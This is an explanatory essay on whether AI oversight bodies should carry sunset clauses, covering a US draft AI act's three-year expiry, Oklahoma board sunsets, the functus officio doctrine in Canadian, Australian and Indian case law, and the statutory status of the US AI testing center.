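# Sunset clauses for AI oversight bodies: should an agency's authority end automatically when its mandate expires?

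## What it means for an agency's mandate to expire

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or a public body on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislatures have long attached such clauses to tax breaks, surveillance powers and licensing boards. They now have to decide whether to attach them to bodies that oversee artificial intelligence, such as review panels, regulators and AI safety institutes. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, usually without power to compel companies. The question draws on an older legal idea. Lawyers call an office *functus officio*, Latin for "having performed the office", when its power has ended because its task is done or its term is over, without anyone having to dismiss the officeholder.

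The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposed a Center for AI Standards and Innovation under the Secretary of Commerce. The draft listed 27 duties for the center, including evaluating AI systems and licensing private auditors, and added that the whole section "shall terminate" three years after enactment. If such a law were enacted on December 7, 2026, the center's authority would end on Friday, December 7, 2029. If the staff were then halfway through examining a new model that its developer meant to release within days, and the bill to renew the center were still in committee, what could the staff lawfully do on Monday?

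Under the wording of the draft, the center could do very little in its own name after its mandate expires. The section that terminates contains the duty to evaluate models, the power to charge fees, the freedom to hire experts outside the ordinary pay rules, and the rule that keeps developers' information confidential. The staff could not start a new test under that section, and because it has no rule for unfinished work, it is doubtful whether they could finish a test already under way. They might still be employees of the Commerce Department, and the department might have some other power that covers testing a model with its developer's consent. It is harder to justify licensing an auditor or charging a fee on the basis of consent. It is also unclear whether the confidentiality rule would still protect information that a developer handed over while the rule was in force.

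### The terms

The center's *mandate* is the task and powers set out in the law that created it. Those powers end that Friday if nobody acts, a rule called *lapse by default*. To prevent this, Congress would have to pass a *reauthorization*, a new law that renews an expiring or expired mandate. A reauthorization needs the same committee approval, votes and presidential signature as any other law.

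Two further provisions can make a mandate's expiry less abrupt. A *wind-down period* is a limited time after the end date in which a body may finish or hand over its work but start nothing new. With a six-month wind-down period, the staff could complete the examination and pass the results to another office. A *savings clause* preserves pending cases, penalties or rights after a law ends. If the government were already suing the developer over a false safety report, a savings clause would let the case continue after the law expired. A savings clause for lawsuits would not by itself let anyone finish the examination.

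An automatic end date changes who can end an agency, because a governor can close it by vetoing its extension. Oklahoma gives many of its boards an end date. In April 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt vetoed a bill to extend the Board of Chiropractic Examiners to July 2031. In the veto message, the Oklahoma Governor's Office (2026) supported licensing chiropractors but objected to "the rubber stamping of licensing boards through the sunset process". Several Oklahoma bodies reached their end dates on July 1 after similar vetoes. According to Thaler (2026), in *Here are the Oklahoma state agencies, advisory boards facing sunset*, that was the last day of operation for some, while the chiropractic board had a year to wind down. If the board had had no end date, the veto could not have closed it, because vetoing a bill does not abolish a body that would otherwise continue.

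### Four ways a body can stop

A public body can end because its term expires or because it has finished its task. US law has a category that combines the two. Title 5 of the U.S. Code (*Government Organization and Employees*) defines a "temporary organization" as a commission, board or similar body that a law or executive order sets up for no more than three years to carry out a specific study or project, and that ends when the project is complete. A commission that had to write one report on AI and elections would fit this definition, but a center that has to keep testing new models would not, because its work has no set end.

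Abolition differs from expiry because it takes a new decision by someone with the power to make it. In May 2026 the Oklahoma Governor's Office (2026) welcomed an act that extended the state's cosmetology board and eliminated its advisory board on massage therapy. If an executive order created the agency, a later order can revoke it. President Clinton set up a Commission to Study Capital Budgeting by executive order in March 1997, and another revoked that order in September 1999 (U.S. Code, 2016).

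An agency can also continue to exist in law but be unable to act because it has no money, no members or too few members for a quorum (the minimum number needed to make a decision). The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign-finance law, has lacked a quorum since May 1, 2025. It has six seats and needs four votes for most substantive decisions. A year after it lost its quorum, its chair said in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (2026) that staff were still reviewing financial reports, accepting complaints and recommending which ones to pursue, but the commission could not resolve enforcement cases, make rules, issue advisory opinions or litigate most cases. By December 2026, the gap had lasted 19 months and dozens of complaints were likely to be dismissed, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign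 Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

An agency that loses its quorum still exists in law, though to a company under investigation the loss may feel much like the agency's end. Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, explains that the campaign-finance rules stay in force while the commission lacks a quorum, and that it may enforce them once it has one again. New members are enough for it to resume enforcement, whereas a testing center whose mandate had expired would need a new law to reopen.

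Only expiry and completion resemble functus officio, because in both the original grant of power set a limit, and reaching it ends the power without any further act. Abolition requires a further act, and a commission without a quorum keeps its powers but lacks the members to use them. The difference matters for sunset clauses because removing an end date protects an agency only from expiry. An agency with no end date in its statute can still be abolished, or be crippled for years without a quorum.

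### What the end date applies to

"The agency's authority expires in 2029" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for the staff on Monday.

The expiry date may apply to the body itself, as in the draft AI bill, or to a single power, while the agencies that use it continue their other work. The 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats is an example of an expiring power. It has lapsed twice and is due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A legislature could do the same with AI oversight, for example by creating a permanent testing center but giving it the power to demand access to unreleased models for only three years.

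An expiry date may also apply to a single order or appointment. If a regulator orders a developer to hold back a model for 90 days, the regulator still exists when the order expires and can consider another. An order with no end date causes more trouble if the body that issued it has expired, because the developer has nobody to ask to remove it.

Appointments often have less strict end dates than bodies do. Members of the Federal Election Commission serve six-year terms but may stay on in holdover status until someone replaces them. Broussard's term ended on April 30, 2023, and she signed her statement on the missing quorum, as chair, exactly three years later. A body and its employees can also have different end dates. A temporary organization may exist for three years at most, but its employees' appointments may last three years and be extended for up to two more. Whether an official still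 has power therefore depends on the official's term, the body's term and the term of the particular power.

### Who founded the body, and who pays for it

When a legislature creates a body by statute, the executive alone cannot close it. The president may leave its seats empty, but the body legally exists until another statute abolishes it or it reaches an end date set in the original statute. A body created by executive decision has less protection, because the executive can rename, move or close it without asking the legislature.

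The existing US testing center belongs to this weaker class. Known until recently as CAISI, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the House draft would write existing programs of this kind into law. This complicates the Friday deadline, because a center that existed before its statute might return to its earlier footing when the statute ends instead of closing. The Secretary of Commerce might then try to keep it running by executive decision. It is uncertain whether that would work, partly because Congress would have told the center to end and partly because of funding.

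Federal law limits how long an agency created by executive order can operate without funding approved by law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, an agency that has existed for more than a year may not pay its expenses without a specific appropriation or a specific authorization by law. The rule dates from 1944. To prevent evasion, if a later agency takes over substantially the same duties as one created by executive order, its age is counted from the founding of the earlier agency. Other agencies may not use their own funds to do the barred agency's work unless a law specifically allows it. A unit inside a department, such as the testing center, may avoid this limit by relying on the department's own powers and budget, but a free-standing AI panel created by executive order would be subject to it after twelve months.

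US federal law separates the authority to act from the money to act, though people often confuse the two. An *authorization* defines what the government may do. It can create an agency, continue it or set its tasks. An *appropriation* lets the agency spend. Authorizations may be permanent or carry sunset provisions, while appropriations usually follow a yearly cycle (Saturno, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, 2023). The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes broad enabling legislation, which creates an agency or program, from an *authorization of appropriations*, which indicates how much funding lawmakers envision for it. The expiry of an authorization of appropriations does not end the agency.

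Congress can even keep funding an agency after its authorization expires. The requirement that authorization precede appropriation is an internal rule, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. Members can object to an unauthorized item, but the House can waive the objection, and an appropriation that passes is valid law. Saturno explains that a new appropriation is a sufficient legal basis for continuing a program whose funding authorization has expired, unless Congress has indicated that it wants the program to end. A clause under which a section "shall terminate" looks like such an indication. A later appropriation act could probably still keep the center going, because the more recent of two conflicting statutes governs, but Congress would be wise to say so explicitly.

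Conversely, Congress sometimes provides too little money for an agency to perform all its legal duties, but those duties remain. Congress can also forbid the use of funds for a particular task, which stops the work without changing the law that requires it.

Under the draft AI bill, the center's mandate and its authorization of appropriations would expire separately. The bill would authorize $100 million for the center in each of the fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029, the last of which ends on September 30, 2029. On the dates supposed above, the center would then have a valid mandate for about ten weeks but no authorization of new appropriations for the current year. It could live on fees, which the director could spend without further appropriation, and on leftover money, which would stay available until spent. When the mandate expired on December 7, there might still be plenty in the account,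 but the fees are for carrying out the center's listed functions, which would have ended.

Limited authorizations were once unusual in Washington. At the end of the Second World War, an estimated 95 percent of federal programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorization. In 1965, the government's budget director told Congress that nearly a third of the budget depended on a renewal law every year. According to Saturno, this changed because the committees that wrote the laws wanted to review the agencies more closely and have more influence over them and their funding.

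### Where the positions part

There are three positions on how an AI oversight body's mandate should end. The first is that it should lapse unless the legislature renews it. Governor Stitt of Oklahoma defended that rule for state boards in May 2026, after legislators failed to override his veto of a bill removing the end dates from 39 of them. Such dates "force government to justify its existence", he said in the Oklahoma Governor's Office's *Governor Stitt Celebrates Win for Accountability and Government Reform* (2026). The second is that a mandate should last until the legislature repeals it. Osburn, who sponsored the vetoed bill, called the existing system arbitrary and complained of continuing uncertainty for boards that regulate critical services, in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Osburn Condemns Gov's Veto of Sunset Act Reform* (2026). The third is a compromise that keeps some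 of the pressure of a deadline without putting the whole body at risk. A law can require a review on a fixed date but let the body continue regardless. It can provide for *tacit renewal*, in which the mandate renews automatically unless a named institution objects. Or it can make the regulator permanent and let its individual orders expire.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an end date makes legislators examine an agency or whether they extend the date at the last minute without looking. People also disagree about how much damage a lapse does, which depends on what the agency was doing at the time and how quickly it can be restored. Another question is who controls renewal, since a deadline gives bargaining power to whoever can block the extension, and that may be a committee chair or a president who wants the agency gone for unrelated reasons. Finally, people differ on what remains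 valid after the mandate expires, including the licenses the agency granted to auditors, the penalties it had begun to impose, and the tests it had not finished.

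## Functus officio: when the law treats an office's power as ended

Functus officio covers two quite different situations in which an official's power has ended. A judge who has given final judgment in a case cannot change it, although she is still a judge and can hear other cases. An official whose term has run out cannot decide anything. The 1979 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* put both under one entry. The best-known cases are about attempts to reopen decisions. A sunset clause ends power through expiry, which leaves much less room for exceptions.

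### From courts to public bodies

The rule against reopening final decisions began in the English courts. Judges of the Court of Chancery could rehear their own cases until the Judicature Acts of the 1870s gave that power to a new Court of Appeal. In 1879 the new court concluded, in *In re St. Nazaire Co.*, that a judge could no longer reopen a final decision. The bar applied only once the formal judgment was on the court's record. Even then, a judge could correct a slip in the drafting or fix wording that failed to express what the court had plainly meant. The Supreme Court of Canada traced this history in a 1989 judgment, which Finkelstein and Vegh (2010) reproduced in *Book of Materials for Submissions of Union Gas Limited on Preliminary Motion* for a dispute before an energy regulator.

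Arbitrators came under a similar rule. A British Columbia court held in 1913 that an arbitrator has made an award once he has written and published it. After that he may correct clerical mistakes and little else. The losing side often cannot appeal on the merits either, so a mistaken award can stand.

The reasons for finality are practical. Someone who has won a license or a pension needs to be able to rely on it, and someone who has lost needs a fixed decision to appeal against. Sibley (2024), in *Public Law Essentials*, a guide to Australian law, adds that people who dislike a decision would otherwise keep coming back, to the detriment of everyone else involved. Officials can prolong a case too. A workers' compensation tribunal in British Columbia had a statutory power to reopen decisions to "cure a jurisdictional defect", which it interpreted as covering any of its own decisions that were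 patently unreasonable. Administrative Law Matters' *Reopening Decided Cases*, a commentary on a 2014 appeal, objects that a tribunal with so broad a power could keep reconsidering its own reconsiderations indefinitely.

### Chandler v Alberta Association of Architects

The leading case on how far the rule binds public bodies began in June 1984, when the Chandler Kennedy Architectural Group, a firm in Alberta, filed for insolvency. The province's association of architects had a Practice Review Board that studied how firms worked and reported to the association's council, with recommendations if it saw fit. The board opened a review of the firm on its own initiative and held eighteen days of hearings. The chairman assured the architects' side during the hearings that the board was not trying to find fault or guilt on specific complaints.

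In its report of March 1985, the board made 21 findings of unprofessional conduct, fined six architects a total of $127,500 and suspended them for between six months and two years. It also ordered the architects to pay the hearing's costs of about $200,000.

The board had no power to do any of this. Discipline was the job of a different body, the Complaint Review Committee, and the Alberta courts threw out the findings and the penalties. A month later the board told the architects that it meant to continue the original hearing to consider writing a further report or referring the matter to the committee. The architects asked a court to stop it. A judge agreed that the board had finished its job and was functus officio, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. In October 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled three to two that the board could continue.

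Justice Sopinka, for the majority, accepted that the doctrine applies to tribunals. Once a tribunal has reached a final decision under its statute, it cannot revisit that decision just because it has changed its mind, made an error within its jurisdiction or found that circumstances have changed. It may correct slips, and it may reopen a case if its statute says so, but the Architects Act gave no power to reopen. Sopinka still thought the rule should be "more flexible and less formalistic" for tribunals than for courts, because the courts' rule had developed alongside a full right of appeal. Where the parties can appeal only on a point of law, reopening may be the only way to give them the relief a full appeal would have given.

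That flexibility mattered because the board had left part of its work undone. Sopinka held that a tribunal should be able to complete its statutory task if it has failed to decide an issue that was properly before it. The board had never considered making recommendations, because it wrongly believed that it could punish the architects itself. Its decision to punish them was legally void, so there was no final decision to protect. Because the hearing had been valid up to that decision, the board could continue it instead of starting again, provided that both sides could bring more evidence and argument. The board would have had to start again if a fault had tainted the whole proceeding, such as the denial of a fair hearing.

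Sopinka also ruled that a tribunal that can choose between several remedies cannot pick one and come back later for another. Reserving the right to return does not keep the case open unless the tribunal's statute allows provisional orders.

Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, dissenting with Justice La Forest, thought the board was plainly functus officio once it handed down its decision. Its members had signed the report under the heading "Conclusions", and the suspensions took effect at once. In her view, a decision could be final even if it was wrong or beyond the board's powers. If the board had neglected a duty to consider recommendations, a court could order it to reconsider the whole matter. It was unclear whether this duty existed, because the regulation provided that the board "may shall" make directions or recommendations.

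She worried that parties would never be secure if a board could correct its own mistakes as it pleased. That concern applied less to the architects than to most parties, because they had themselves persuaded the courts to strike out the penalties and so were not relying on any settled decision. Her question about when a body's work is finished is harder to answer, and it arises with any body whose task is loosely worded.

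### Reopening a decision after Chandler

Since Chandler, Canadian courts have not always applied the doctrine consistently. *Doctrine of Functus Officio* (2020), an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, discusses these inconsistencies and proposes a new test for when to suspend the doctrine.

A new officeholder can sometimes reopen what a predecessor closed. Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner investigates wrongdoing in government and reprisals against those who report it. Justice Trudel recounted on appeal that Commissioner Mario Dion reviewed all the files his predecessor, Christiane Ouimet, had closed between April 2007 and December 2010. Dion declined to reopen the complaint of two Health Canada employees, who challenged his decision in court. The statute had no provision on reopening files. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Functus Officio in Administrative Law* (2013),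 the trial judge held that the commissioner could still reopen an investigation on the grounds in Chandler, and that only express words in the statute would rule this out. The judge also found Dion's refusal reasonable.

An office can lose one power over a case and keep another. Noël (2016), in *Charbel El-Helou v. Courts Administration Service*, considered a complaint of reprisal that the integrity commissioner had referred to a tribunal. A second investigation found no reasonable grounds for the complaint. The commissioner could no longer dismiss it, because the tribunal had charge of it. But the statute required him to take the position in the public interest, so he could tell the tribunal that he no longer supported the complaint.

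In a recent Canadian case, an oversight agency demanded evidence after it had already delivered its report. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency was examining how the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had handled a terrorism suspect whom the FBI arrested in 2016. The police refused to hand over the legal advice they had received. Craig Forcese, who was leading the investigation, reported what he could in December 2022 without waiting for a court to settle the dispute. He stated that he was keeping the investigation open on the questions that depended on the withheld advice, and in February 2024 he issued a summons for it.

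The government argued that because the statute called for a report "on completion of an investigation", Forcese had shown that he was finished by reporting. Norris (2025), in *Attorney General of Canada v. Osama El-Bahnasawy*, rejected this argument because Forcese had split the investigation in two and had not reversed any of his decisions, and the police had no reason to be surprised. This is in slight tension with Sopinka's warning about reserving a right to return, though Sopinka was concerned with a body that had already chosen its remedy. Norris decided only that Forcese's view of his own powers was reasonable. He also thought that splitting the inquiry had caused needless confusion, and that a summons in April 2022 would probably have been quicker.

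Australian judges first ask whether a decision was made. Sibley explains that an official must both reach a conclusion and make it known through an outward act. In a 2018 case, a tax official sent a letter, produced with a template computer program, that appeared to waive an interest charge. Two years later, a second notice demanded the interest. Two judges held that the letter did not prevent the later demand, because the official had never considered whether to waive the charge. Judges have also disagreed about the outward act. In a refugee case, three judges could not agree on whether a decision becomes final when it reaches the tribunal's registry or only when the tribunal sends it to a party.

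After making a decision, an Australian official needs a legal basis for making another. Federal law lets officials exercise a statutory power "from time to time as occasion requires", unless the particular statute shows a contrary intention. Justice Gummow warned in 1990 that some powers can nevertheless be used only once. Courts are more willing to allow a second use when the facts have changed, and in 2016 they allowed one for a visa cancellation that followed a relevant new fact.

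The nearest Australian counterpart to *Chandler* is *Bhardwaj* (2002). An immigration tribunal upheld the refusal of a visa after the applicant failed to appear. He had sent a fax the day before to say he was ill, but it had not reached the tribunal member. The tribunal held another hearing and made a second decision, which the High Court upheld because the tribunal had not done its job the first time and so still had to do it.

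Later judges have refused to treat *Bhardwaj* as a general permission to start over. In a 2008 Federal Court case, an agency had taken chemical products off its register because it believed the applicant had obtained the registrations by fraud, which would have made them void from the start. Justice Gilmour was not persuaded of the fraud, and held that the agency should have gone to court instead of "resorting to self-help". Similarly, an AI regulator that came to regret an approval and believed it was void would be unwise to act on that belief without a court's ruling, especially if other companies had already built products on the approved model.

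### Bodies that investigate and advise

The rule against reopening is weakest for bodies that investigate and make recommendations, which is what most AI safety institutes do. Norris cites a 2004 ruling of Canada's Federal Court that functus officio does not apply to investigations ending in findings and recommendations. Unlike a binding decision, a recommendation leaves it to someone else to settle a person's rights. The committees that screen complaints against doctors and other professionals are similar, since they usually cannot make findings of fact or punish anyone. WeirFoulds' *The Functus Officio Doctrine* (2016), a law firm's review of the Canadian cases, lists several in which such a committee could reconsider, for instance after receiving new information about a file it had closed without a full investigation. The committee usually loses this freedom when a disciplinary panel takes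 over the case. Interim orders, such as temporary suspensions, are different because they continue to have effect, and a committee that imposes one must be able to change it.

New evidence can also lead the law to treat an old matter as a new one. The Law Society of the Australian Capital Territory dismissed a complaint against a lawyer in February 2019 without investigating it. A second complaint arose from the same sale of a legal practice, and this time the society investigated and sought disciplinary action. The lawyer argued that the society had already used up its power. Sibley and Biddle (2023), in *Try and try again*, report that the court disagreed, because the second complaint came with fresh evidence and alleged different misconduct, some of which occurred after the dismissal. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2024.

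Officials sometimes treat a decision as final when the courts would let them reopen it. In *Kurukkal v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (Mactavish, 2009), an immigration officer refused a widower's application because he had not sent his wife's death certificate in time, then considered the matter closed. Earlier immigration cases were divided on whether the doctrine applied. Mactavish held that a statute's silence about reopening a decision of this kind does not necessarily mean that Parliament intended to prevent it. An advisory body may still lack the power to reopen its work. In 1978 an Ontario court agreed with a planning board that it could not rehear its own report to a minister, because its statute let it review any "decision, approval or order", and a report was none of these. A legislature that wants an advisory panel to be able to correct its reports would do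 better to say so in the statute than to rely on the doctrine's flexibility.

### When the appointment or the term runs out

Every body in those cases still existed when it tried to act again. The law is stricter with officials whose authority has ended, and for a different reason. *Nainesh Sanghvi & Others Versus The State of Maharashtra* (Borkar, 2025), a Bombay High Court judgment, starts from the principle that an officer acting under a statute has only the authority that the statute or the appointing official gives him, and loses it as soon as it is withdrawn.

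In that case an officer took on an inquiry into losses at a cooperative society in October 2019. The law gave him a year, with possible extensions. By February 14, 2022 he had still not reported, and the registrar of cooperatives replaced him because of the delay. Two weeks later he wrote his report anyway, and the registrar's office relied on it to hold members of the society's managing committee liable for about 4.9 million rupees. The officer said that nobody had told him he had been replaced. Borkar held that this made no difference, because otherwise the validity of a report would depend on what an officer said he knew. The report was void, and so was the demand for money based on it. A successor could still take over the existing record, hear the parties again and write a new report.

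The old officer was well over a year past his original deadline, but Borkar based the ruling on his replacement and did not hold that the inquiry had ended automatically when the year was up. The case therefore leaves open what happens to an inquiry that only reports late. Lawyers defending the report cited India's arbitration law, under which, they argued, a delay does not automatically end the proceedings. Borkar accepted that an arbitration may continue unless a specific order terminates it, but thought the rules for cooperative societies were too different for the comparison to help. Missing a reporting deadline thus does not necessarily end an officer's authority.

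When a body expires, a lawsuit over who belongs on it can become moot. Mary Frances Berry, a member of the US Commission on Civil Rights, sued after President Reagan tried to remove her. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in a very short order, *Mary Frances Berry v. Ronald Reagan, President, United States of America* (1984). The judges vacated the lower court's judgment and directed it to dismiss the suit as moot because the commission's statutory period "as presently constituted" had expired. They declined to say anything more about tenure of office.

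The case shows that expiry can end a dispute over an agency's independence without a final ruling on who was right. The judges did not use the words "functus officio" in their order, and they did not have to decide what legal effect an act of the expired commission would have had.

This strict rule has exceptions, including savings clauses, holdover terms and the de facto officer doctrine, which can protect people who relied on someone who only appeared to hold office. But an expired body cannot revive itself by pointing to unfinished work. Chandler let the Alberta board complete its task, but that board still had its powers, so the case does not support restoring powers to a body that has lost them.

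### Does the doctrine give a reason to set an end date?

Functus officio determines what happens once an office reaches the limit of its power, but whoever grants the power chooses that limit. The fact that expired bodies cannot act therefore does not show that AI regulators should expire. A supporter of sunset clauses needs another reason, and might look for one in the purposes behind the doctrine.

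The need for certainty is a reason to close a case, but it doesn't justify ending an agency's authority, since a regulator can close one case and move on to the next. If a regulator clears a model for release, the developer wants the clearance to last, which doesn't require abolishing the regulator. Companies' reliance on a licensing system may even be a reason against an end date, since those that have planned around the system could lose if it ended suddenly.

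The limits of delegated power seem to offer a more promising argument for an expiry date. An agency gets its authority from the legislature, which should be able to take it back. But the legislature can already do that by repealing the law, and it can also limit delegated power by restricting an agency's subject matter, budget or powers to compel. The principle therefore does not require an expiry date. A legislature may still prefer one because repeal is difficult in practice, but that is a political argument that the doctrine does not strengthen.

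L'Heureux-Dubé's question is better support for a fixed expiry date. A body is a poor judge of when its own work is finished, and if its task is vague, it can always find something it has not yet decided. A date is harder to reinterpret. The value of this advantage depends on whether the work has an end.

Suppose a law creates a panel to report by June 30, 2027 on whether one new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The panel reports on June 1, and new test results arrive on June 10. Under the Canadian approach, the panel could probably add to its report, particularly if it had stated which questions it was leaving open. If the panel instead fails to report by June 30, its power to report late depends on the law's wording. "The panel shall report by June 30" sets a deadline, and a court might accept a late report. If the law provides that the panel "shall cease to exist on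 June 30", the panel no longer exists to deliver one after that date.

The panel might also make the Alberta board's mistake and order the developer to withdraw the model. If a court struck down the order in September, under Chandler a panel that still existed could go back and make the recommendation it should have made. This panel would no longer exist, and its work would be wasted unless another body had the power to take over the record. The risk is plausible, since the architects' dispute lasted more than four years after the board's report. Even so, an end date suits the panel well enough, because it had one task and the date mostly confirms an ending that would have come anyway. Some extra time for corrections would have few drawbacks.

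Suppose the law creates a standing institute to test every advanced model before release. The institute finishes its report on one model in April, and in May the developer retrains the model and gives it new abilities. The institute may be unable to rewrite the April report, but it can test the new version, much as the Australian law society could investigate a second complaint. It can use its power from time to time, as occasion requires, and that power doesn't end however many reports it finishes. If the law closes the institute at the end of 2029, developers will presumably still be releasing models that need testing.

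A legislature could give the institute a task that it can complete, such as developing test methods for private auditors to take over. Someone would then have to decide whether the methods were good enough, and the institute's own staff would be poor judges of that. Without such a task, the institute would never have "performed the office", as the Latin phrase puts it, and its end date would only serve to make the legislature reconsider it.

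## How long today's AI oversight bodies are set to last

The main US body for testing AI models has no end date, because Congress has never given it a mandate that could expire. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The institute could not compel companies to do anything, but the leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

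Most proposals to establish the center in law came from Representative Jay Obernolte of California. In the summer of 2026 he backed three texts that differ on how long AI oversight should last. One would end it after three years, one would authorize funding for six years, and one has no general end date.

### A center without a statute

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, reports these details and puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth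 of what its British counterpart gets.

It is also unclear who runs the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to those two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A month later, the Associated Press described the arrangement as informal. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but they are broadly consistent.

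Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. None of these changes required a vote in Congress.

The center has so far stayed open without a statute. It has lasted beyond the administration that founded it and into 2026, when a three-year mandate starting in 2023 would have expired. But it is now a different kind of body, with no permanent leader and no published results.

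A statute would solve some of these problems. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the discussion draft that would have set up a center for three years, would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the Secretary of Commerce would choose the director, and the draft sets no fixed term for the director and no limits on dismissal. An administration that disliked the center's findings could presumably replace its director.

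### The end dates in the Great American AI Act

Four main parts of the first title of Obernolte and Trahan's draft would expire three years after enactment. Section 102 would create the center. Section 111 would require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Section 112 would require the largest of these developers to hire private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the center would license. Section 121, the preemption clause, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models.

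The Commerce Secretary's power to write regulations under section 111 has a separate end date that falls on the same day, with an exception for ministerial corrections. Section 113, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, has no end date.

The four end dates are worded differently. The center's section "shall terminate", with no mention of renewal, while the other three "cease to have effect" after three years "unless Congress acts to reauthorize" them before then. The difference probably has little legal effect, because Congress can always extend a law before it ends, and a mention of renewal does not bind a later Congress. If Congress did nothing, all four parts would end on the same day.

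The wording could still cause trouble if Congress renewed only some of the parts. The draft defines "Director" as the director of the center that section 102 creates. That person licenses the auditors, receives their reports and can revoke their licenses. If Congress extended sections 111 and 112 because their wording called for it, but overlooked the center, developers would still have to hire licensed auditors while nobody held the office that issues the licenses. A careful drafter would notice this, but renewal bills written in the last days before a deadline are not always drafted carefully.

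Congress often has to return to such expiration dates. Section 301 of the same draft, for example, would reauthorize the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which covers the sharing of cyber threat information and has already lapsed twice.

### What would happen in the three years

The three years would start when the president signed the law, well before the center could do most of its work. The table shows the latest dates the draft allows, again assuming it became law on December 7, 2026.

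| Latest date | Months after enactment | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2027 | 2 | The Commerce Secretary establishes the center |
| May 5, 2027 | 5 | The Secretary appoints a director |
| June 5, 2027 | 6 | The director opens confidential channels for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks |
| December 7, 2027 | 12 | Large developers publish their safety frameworks and hire their first licensed auditors |
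| January 1, 2028 | 13 | The director sends Congress the first annual reports |
| June 7, 2028 | 18 | Second round of audits |
| December 7, 2028 | 24 | Third round of audits |
| January 1, 2029 | 25 | Second annual reports |
| June 7, 2029 | 30 | Fourth round of audits |
| December 7, 2029 | 36 | The center, the reporting rules, the audits and preemption all end |

The Commerce Department could move faster than this because it already has a staffed center. But that center has gone months without a permanent director, and the draft has no penalty if the Secretary misses the deadline for appointing one. A director appointed on the last permitted day would have one month to set up the reporting channels.

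Licensing auditors in time is a bigger problem. Before developers can hire a licensed auditor, the director has to write rules on conflicts of interest, on how organizations apply for a license and on what an audit must cover. As in ordinary federal rulemaking, the director has to publish the proposed rules and consider public comments. Applicants then have to submit detailed plans, and the director can grant a license only after finding each part of a plan adequate. A director appointed in May would have seven months for all of this.

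The draft sets a deadline for developers to hire a licensed auditor but none for the director to license one. If no auditor had a license by December 2027, every large developer would miss its deadline. The first round of audits would be delayed, but the end date would not change.

### How many audits Congress would see

The draft is slightly inconsistent about how often audits must happen. Section 112(b) requires a large developer to retain an auditor within a year of enactment "and semi-annually thereafter". Two other passages also assume audits every six months: one lets the director require them more often than that, and the other refers to "semi-annual" reports. But section 112(f) lets the director order audits "more frequently than once every 12 months", which would make little sense if large developers already needed two a year, and looks like a leftover from an earlier version. The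 six-month rule is the better reading because the passage that creates the duty uses it and the rest of the section mostly agrees.

On that reading, four rounds would begin before the law expired, and a fifth would be due the day it expired. If audits were yearly, only two would begin before then, and a third would be due that day.

Congress would have to decide before then. If each round took three months and a House committee started work on a renewal bill in January 2029, it would have two complete rounds to review and a third in progress. If audits were yearly, it would have one complete round. The committee could wait for the fourth round, which would finish in about September 2029, but it would then have three months to hold hearings, write a bill and pass it in both chambers. A new president would also have taken office that January and might feel no attachment to a center set up by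 an earlier administration.

The reports to Congress would be poorly timed. From January 1, 2028, the director would have to report every year on the safety incidents that developers had disclosed, recommend changes to the law and identify gaps in the center's powers. The first reports would be due 25 days after the deadline for hiring the first auditors, so they could contain almost nothing about audits. The January 2029 reports would be the first to draw on audit results and the last before the law expired. The next would be due on January 1, 2030, when the director's position would no longer exist.

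Legislators would depend heavily on these reports because the audits would be largely confidential. The draft exempts the audits from public records requests and leaves the director to publish summaries of the findings across companies, redacted as the director thinks necessary. The director would therefore be the main source of evidence on whether their own center should continue. That may work if the center publishes good summaries, but the present center's silence in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it would.

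A later end date would help more than a change of wording. With a five-year mandate and the same schedule, a committee starting work eleven months before expiry would have six complete rounds to review instead of two. Congress could also count the mandate from the day the director licensed the first auditor, so that a slow start did not use up the trial period. Neither change would guarantee that anyone read the results, but a mandate that ends three years after enactment produces few results to read.

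### The CAISI bill

On June 25, 2026, three weeks after the draft came out, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill by Obernolte. It would write the center into law, rename it again, this time as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

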